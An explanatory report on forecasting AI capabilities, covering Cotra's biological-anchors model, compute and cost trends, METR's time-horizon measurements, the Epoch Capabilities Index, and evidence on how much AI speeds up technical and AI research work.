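An average error of 2% would be excellent for planning a training run, but the method is less helpful for predicting which capability comes next, because it needs a benchmark for the task and past scores on that benchmark. Developers can also train a model on material resembling a test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can make scores look more predictable than they are.

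### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) avoids the problem of predicting individual skills by forecasting one very broad milestone. The draft report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based her estimates of the computation required on human brains and their evolution, because the human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible.

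Her main formula multiplies three quantities:

Training operations = F × H × KP^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time a person would need to take in the same data. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶.
- H is the effective horizon, or how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about one second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to run a business.
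- KP^α is the number of such horizons that training requires. It grows with the number of parameters, P, which Cotra put at around 3 × 10¹⁴.

If each horizon lasts 32 seconds and training requires 3 × 10¹⁴ horizons, training takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³², operations. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to several years plausible, and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The table shows her anchors, with figures from Epoch AI's guide to the model.

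| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Comparable to what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H is between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | H is between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
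| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is higher than a simple count of the brain's operations because Cotra expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. For the evolution figure, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. It is unclear how activity in those worms relates to training an AI. But dropping both of these extreme figures would leave the middle of Cotra's distribution roughly where it was, near the medium-horizon anchor.

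Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She compared this supply with the requirements and estimated a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, a median she rounded to 2050.

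The model also implies that skills with faster feedback should arrive earlier, because the computing power needed for training is proportional to H. A skill whose results show after a day takes 86,400 times as much computing power to train as one whose results show after a second. Cotra thought that short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service, routine coding, scheduling, research assistance and repetitive handwork in factories. She was right to expect early progress in coding and research assistance, but robots have lagged. Language models have also learned to carry out coding projects lasting days, even though most of their training consisted of predicting the next token, so long tasks may not need long training horizons.

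### Why the dates were too late

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but expectations have moved much earlier. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation and that companies would build enormous data centres. Her forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar were also close. But most current forecasts of artificial general intelligence range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022.

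Cotra's main error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but according to Epoch AI's data, they became 200% more efficient, or three times as efficient, each year. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% annual growth and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

Cotra had relied on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something nobody has built. Later research found that the rate can vary tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. AlexNet's task had become easy, so the study underestimated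 progress at the frontier, and Cotra's adjustment lowered the estimate further. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

A rough calculation shows that the forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3, the largest model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10¹¹ times higher. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4-fold growth a year, which closes the gap in 30 years, around 2050. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, total growth is 5.6-fold a year and the date moves to 2035. Alexander's figure for the actual growth in effective compute, 10.7-fold a year, gives 2031, but it also includes longer training runs, which Cotra left out.

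The calculation leaves the requirement unchanged, but the requirement may be wrong too. *Open Thread 422*, also on Alexander's blog, quotes an objection from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. To estimate how much less efficient AI was than the brain, Cotra had compared, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But the model needs a figure specifically for 2020, because it counts algorithmic progress from that year. Even at Cotra's slow rate of 30% a year, starting the count 20 years earlier would cut the requirement in 2020 by a factor of about 190.

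In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but argues that the anchors are useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. They gave people in 2020 a reason to take seriously the possibility that it would arrive within decades. But the bounds are very wide, and Cotra placed 10% of the probability above all the anchors.

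### How uncertainty about the requirement affects the date

If a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the capability will arrive in three years, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. More generally, if the requirement is R times today's level and growth is g-fold a year, the wait is log R / log g. The table gives the wait in years.

| Effective compute needed | 5-fold growth | 10-fold growth | 20-fold growth |
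|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 times today's | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 times today's | 7.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

If computing power grows tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes three years. Growth of fivefold or twentyfold a year would change that wait by around a year. A requirement that could be 100 times higher or lower changes it by two years in either direction, and the real uncertainty is often much greater. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, a difference of 13 years at tenfold growth and 34 years at the growth rate she uses.

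Cotra's error in the growth rate still put her forecast off by about 20 years, because the error was large and applied to a gap of more than eleven orders of magnitude. For a capability only a few orders of magnitude away, the compute requirement usually matters more than the growth rate. Forecasters also can't check a requirement until someone meets it, while they can check the growth rate every year.

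A newer approach estimates compute requirements from the measured performance of AI systems instead of from the human brain. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons on coding tasks to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, meaning an AI that a leading company would value above its human software engineers. This requires a guess about how long the horizon must be before AI can replace those engineers, and small differences in that guess can matter as much as Cotra's choice of anchor.

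### How fast the inputs are growing

Computing capacity is still growing quickly, though the rate depends on whether one counts new chips or the total stock. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

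The largest companies have grown faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation has also been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest single data centre, which limits how much computation a developer can concentrate in one place, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year.

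Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the industry's total only if they take a larger share of its chips, so their growth must eventually slow unless chip production speeds up. A modest slowdown would delay near-term capabilities only slightly. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute (the product of the two) would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 10.8-fold. A capability needing 1,000 times today's effective compute would then arrive in 3.4 years instead of 2.9.

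Totals for computing power and other inputs are not enough to forecast which capabilities will arrive first. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* starts from continued growth in compute and forecasts that digital parts of scientific research will advance proportionally more than physical parts by 2030. That forecast also relies on the fact that laboratory experiments and product approvals take time, however much compute a company has.

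### How falling cost can change the order of use

A capability can exist for years before it is cheap enough to use widely. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price per token of models with a given benchmark score may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score.

Suppose AI can already check a hospital's software for security flaws, but the check costs $50,000 and the hospital will pay only $500. If the price falls tenfold a year, the hospital will buy the check in two years. Suppose also that a year from now, AI learns to resolve billing disputes for $1 each, and the hospital will pay $5. The hospital will then use AI for billing a year before it uses AI for security, although the security capability came first. But a criminal who expects to extort $1 million from the hospital can afford the $50,000 search today. Attackers can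 therefore use a capability before defenders are willing to pay for it.

Costs also fall at different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on a harder contest, AIME 2024. If two capabilities arrive together and both cost 100 times too much, the one whose cost falls at the MATH 500 rate becomes affordable in about 1.4 years, and the one whose cost falls at the AIME rate in about 4.

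In software, cost seems to have held AI back less than this might suggest. Redwood Research set various limits on how much an AI could spend relative to the cost of human labour. Under each limit, the time horizon doubled about every three months, so affordable systems were improving about as fast as expensive ones. The data could make AI look more affordable than it is for typical work, though, if AI succeeds mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

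Cheaper computation also lets more people use a capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Once people can run such a model at home, its developer can no longer cut off access to any dangerous capabilities it has.

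## How far can trends in measured performance be extended?

Forecasters can also extrapolate from AI systems' past performance instead of from computing power. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody can forecast test scores for the AI of 2035 because nobody has built a test hard enough to challenge it. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) get around this problem by using scales that cover a wider range of ability. Both have risen fairly steadily for years. But by 2026 METR's longest tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and studies of AI in ordinary work disagree about how well the trends apply there.

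### How METR measures a time horizon

The method has five steps, which METR sets out in its guide:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
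2. Each AI model attempts each task six times, using software tools, and a program scores the results. Staff then check for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and draws a straight line through them.

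The curve in step 3 gives the odds of success as (h/t)^k, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR compared domains, it assumed that each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.8, which makes k about 0.85. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on tasks about a fifth as long as h. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, close to the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

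A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the AI works on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon refers to the average success rate across tasks of that length, so the rate on a single task can differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less.

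In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The doubling time changed, depending on the period:

| Models released | Doubling time, first set of tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row gives the well-known figure of about seven months, and the second gives the newer figure of about four. The new set's long-run figure reuses old measurements for the models before 2023. Progress since 2023 looks faster on the new tasks mainly because the same models received different estimated horizons. GPT-4's fell by 35% for one version and 57% for another, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

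Estimates of how long tasks take people are the weakest part of the data for strong models. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to test how much errors in these times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

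An error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope, but it does change the date at which the line reaches a given task length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts that date by about five months at the faster rate. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. The times for those tasks would then be shorter than a typical professional's, and recent progress would have been faster than it looks. METR hasn't published the data needed to check this.

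### Where the measurements stop

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do so many of the hardest tasks that METR's estimate of its horizon, 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

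Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure in May. METR put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so solving one more or one fewer of them moves the top end of a model's curve a long way. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A model with a horizon of 30 hours and one with a horizon of 100 could get much the same result.

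Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes academics' shock in 2024 that GPQA, a test of hard science questions, had cost about $100,000 to make. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each take a month, or 160 hours, and paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each one, measuring the human completion times alone would cost $2.4 million. If the time horizon doubled every four months, the best models would go from a one-month horizon to a two-month horizon soon after the testers had finished.

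Saturation has already spoiled one prominent forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological-anchors report and now works at METR, predicted how long the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

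Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks and solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was that tasks would have to be more than 100 hours long for AI to fail that often.

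Neither forecast can be scored using the January 2026 tasks. The interval for Mythos Preview contains Cotra's entire original range of 15 to 40 hours, and 100 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure. She also based her second guess less on the trend than on impressive examples, such as AI agents writing a web browser or a C compiler. She acknowledged that those projects had unusually precise specifications.

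### From two days of work to a year

A work year is about 2,000 hours. Starting at 16 hours, seven doublings give 2,048. If METR's trend continued, a model with a one-year horizon would arrive 28 months after Mythos Preview at four months per doubling, and 49 months after it at seven. Counting from METR's measurement in May 2026, that means September 2028 or June 2030. The uncertainty about Mythos Preview's own horizon widens the range:

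| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 32 months | 55 months |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 21 months | 36 months |

A forecast for 80% reliability starts from 3.1 hours instead of 16. This adds more than two doublings, or nine to 17 months.

These figures assume that the trend stays exponential. METR tested other shapes on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. An S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, is harder to rule out because its early part looks like an exponential. Tiny differences in the data would also lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. METR has seen no slowdown, but one would be hard to predict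 from the data.

There is also a reason to expect faster growth. Cotra doubts that many tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Five people can't usefully split the bug fix, because each step depends on the one before. A year-long software project, however, usually consists of many smaller jobs that a team can do in parallel. METR already does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. If big projects are mostly collections of two-week jobs, an AI that reliably does two-week jobs could do big projects too, and measured horizons would rise suddenly.

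Cotra expects splitting up long projects to work only partly. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. A colleague of hers suggests measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since that better reflects the part of a project that can't be split up. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, team time and solo time have been similar, so METR's past data can't show which one AI progress follows.

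### What METR has tried since

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one of METR's newer measures, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is better value below that budget and the human above it. The budget covers labour, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments. Because the result is an amount of improvement instead of a pass or a fail, a strong model can't reach a maximum score by answering every question correctly.

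METR estimated AI models' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Based on interviews with two of them and estimates by an AI model, METR put the human cost of each further 1% of speed at about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. Six AI models then worked from a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 improved its speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These results come from one contest, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

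In November METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exponential trend on checkable tasks can therefore continue for a long time without showing when AI will be able to choose a research direction.

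### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The ECI deals with saturation by linking tests of different difficulty. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit all the scores together. A model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as that difference grows.

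Suppose that on two tests, every ten points of capability triple the odds of a right answer, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Model A scores 90% on an old test, which is odds of 9 to 1, so its capability is 20 points above that test's difficulty. It scores 10% on a new test, so its capability is 20 points below that test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 40 points harder. Model B has never taken the old test, but it scores 50% on the new one, so it is 20 points above Model A. Chains of comparisons like this can connect models released years apart, even if they have no test in common.

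The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In November 2026 Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169, and then found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also report fast growth on their own versions of the index. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, and Anthropic's has sped up more sharply.

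Forecasters also use the ECI to estimate time horizons that METR can no longer measure. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the ECI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's trend since 2023. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation with Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates depend on the relationship still holding for models much stronger than those used to find it.

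A single index is little help in predicting which capability comes next. Two models can each gain 14 points, one through better mathematics and the other through better use of a computer screen, but the first gain brings automated proofs closer and the second brings automated office work closer. The ECI also leaves out any capability that has no benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration in three measures that lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It warned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up.

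*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post about the vertical axis of charts of AI progress, argues that scores show which of two models is better but not how much better. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The ECI turns scores into distances by assuming a particular curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Whether progress appears to be accelerating therefore depends partly on the choice of curve, though the ranking of the models depends on it much less.

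### From tidy tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are much neater than most jobs. METR once scored its tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own account to list ways the tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every task, no task involves working with or against others, and few include a penalty for mistakes or require the careful use of a scarce resource. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

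There is now evidence of rapid progress on ordinary work too. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested more than 40 language models on thousands of text-based tasks drawn from the US government's descriptions of occupations. People with experience of the job judged the results in over 17,000 evaluations, counting an answer as a success if a manager would accept it as at least minimally sufficient without edits. On tasks of three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The task length that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months.

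Task length mattered surprisingly little. When tasks were ten times as long, the success rate fell only from 60% to about 52%. On a curve as steep as the one METR assumed, it would have fallen to about 18%. Mertens and colleagues compare METR's pattern to a crashing wave, in which AI suddenly masters tasks of a certain length, and their own to a rising tide, in which AI gets a little better at nearly everything.

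Horizons are a poor measure when the curve is this flat. Raising the success rate from 60% to 67% makes the horizon ten times as long on the curve from ordinary work, but only about 1.4 times as long on the steeper one. A large rise in the horizon may therefore mean only that models make slightly fewer mistakes. Progress looks slower when measured by failure rates, which halve every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, cutting failures from 35% to 1% would take 12 to 16 years. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 80% to 95% on most such tasks by 2029, if the recent trend continues, and near-perfect work considerably later.

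The study's results probably overstate AI's abilities somewhat. GPT-4 chose the tasks by judging where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and "minimally sufficient" is a low standard. Each task was also a self-contained request, so the models never had to find out what a client really wanted. Legal work had the lowest success rate of the occupations, at 47%, which fits the idea that AI will be late to master work that is hard to check.

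### Naam's objection

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses AI companies' own data to challenge the extrapolations. He argues that AI is far less capable on real research tasks than METR's chart or the ECI would suggest, and that the gap is widening. By his calculations, AI agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and those at OpenAI do so on tasks of about 16 minutes. Horizons projected from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

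Naam reports the basic facts correctly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents that still fail at more than half of these tasks are a long way from doing a month's work alone. OpenAI's earlier account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

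The 33-fold gap is less well supported. It compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with a projected horizon of nearly nine hours. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times OpenAI's figure. Models improved between May and October, so 12 is probably too low, but 33 depends on a rule of thumb from weaker models. Naam also notes that METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because its human testers know the project less well than a company's own staff do. That unfamiliarity could account for most of the difference.

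Whether real horizons are growing slowly depends on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check, if one treats the two groups of tasks as typically lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draws a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
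| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, time horizons inside OpenAI grew nearly as fast as METR's trend. At 80% they hardly grew, because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. These estimates are crude because each month has only two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But they suggest that Naam has found a problem with reliability more than a general slowdown.

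Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in that choice. Such changes could also lower the rate. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If they came to trust the agents more and made four-fifths of the jobs coding, it would fall to 36%, even though the agents were no worse. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates between these extremes for other work, such as 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

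Some requests are also impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's horizon to allow for this and for faulty tools, and says the conclusions hardly change, but the right adjustment is uncertain. METR's tasks avoid this problem because METR checks that they can be done.

Naam is right, as METR itself says, that a horizon on METR's tasks is not the length of job that a company can delegate without checking the result. The difference between the two success rates also affects which work companies can automate first. An agent that succeeds half the time is already useful where people can spot a failure quickly and try again, as with code that has good tests. If a mistake would be serious or hard to notice, companies have to wait for agents that succeed 80%, 99% or more of the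 time, and on OpenAI's figures that could take much longer than METR's chart suggests.

### How much evidence lies behind the trends

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (August 2026) examined whether public data can support forecasts with specific dates. The audit covered 62 selected AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with openly available weights. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models have largely stopped disclosing their training compute, and no open model in the sample had a METR time horizon. Any forecast that uses public data like these to predict time horizons from training compute therefore rests on a handful of mostly older models.

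The evidence also comes from few places, with 52 of the audit's 71 substantive measurements (73%) coming from METR's time horizon programme. These 52 share the same tasks, human times and scoring methods, so an error in any of those would make many of them wrong in the same direction. Costa points out that no other organisation has run a similar programme for long enough to check METR's, but doesn't blame METR, whose openness made the audit possible.

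Changing to a new version of a test can also distort the trend. Seven models had results on both the old and new sets of METR tasks, and each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Joining the two records without adjustment would make progress seem to speed up where they meet. With only seven models, the plausible range runs from almost no difference to 1.4 doublings, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The audit doesn't cover every AI system, and companies' private records may be much fuller.

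Costa proposes that forecasters who give a date should state exactly what they are measuring, which version of a test they are using, and how well their method predicted past results. For the forecast of a one-year horizon by September 2028, they would have to specify whether the horizon means 50% or 80% success, how much the AI may spend, and which tasks count. They would also need a set of year-long tasks with measured human completion times, which nobody has.

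## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Trends in AI performance would steepen if AI sped up AI research, which has probably begun at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and most of the difference probably came from AI. But estimates of how much AI helps with technical work range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they measure different things.

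### Three kinds of speed-up

AI can speed up a single task, increase a researcher's total output, or speed up progress across a whole company or field. The gain usually gets smaller at each broader level.

Suppose a project takes ten days and half of that is coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the five days of coding become half a day and the project takes 5.5 days. A tenfold gain on one kind of task has made the researcher only about 1.8 times faster. More generally, if a share p of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the total speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s):

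| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they code more when coding takes less time. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas.

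AI can speed up a company's researchers more than it speeds up the company's progress, because research also needs computing power. If the company's chips are already in constant use, a researcher who prepares experiments twice as fast will mostly wait longer to run them. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as hiring, so faster improvement in a company's models doesn't prove that AI contributed to it.

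### Timing programmers

The best-controlled evidence concerns single tasks. In a 2025 trial, METR studied 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

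The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, an article on whether AI really speeds up coding, quotes participant Quentin Anthony. He compared the tools to a button with a 1% chance of solving everything, and said it is more fun to keep pressing the button than to do the work the hard way. He also blamed social media for distracting developers. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, told IBM that the team could not yet explain why the developers misjudged the effect.

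METR (2025) also ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Developers who accept such code have to spend time repairing it, which may explain part of the slowdown.

The trial is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026, because its participants knew their projects unusually well, and so had less to gain from help, and the models are now several generations old. Its finding about beliefs remains more relevant. Skilled people misjudged even whether AI was helping them, and much of the later evidence consists of people's beliefs about their own productivity.

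By February 2026 the result had reversed, and developers in METR's follow-up study appeared to be faster with AI. The size of the gain was hard to estimate because between 30% and 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they were keeping some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI.

The tasks developers held back from the trial were probably the ones on which AI helped most. For example, if AI cuts six of a developer's ten one-hour tasks to 55 minutes each and the other four to 20 minutes each, all ten take 410 minutes instead of 600, a speed-up of about 1.5. If the developer withheld those four, the measured speed-up would be only 1.1. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound, though it thought the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. The trial also likely missed the heaviest users of AI.

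### Asking workers

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) had expected the gain in speed to exceed the gain in value.

For example, a researcher might go from running four experiments a month to running twelve. The extra eight were not worth doing when experiments took longer. If each is worth a quarter as much as one of the original four, together they add the value of two. The researcher runs experiments three times as fast, but the value of a month's work rises only 1.5 times, from four to six.

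Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. Their answers were fairly consistent, and METR saw serious anomalies in only 3% of them. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as the 2025 trial showed, and METR's own staff gave lower figures than other respondents.

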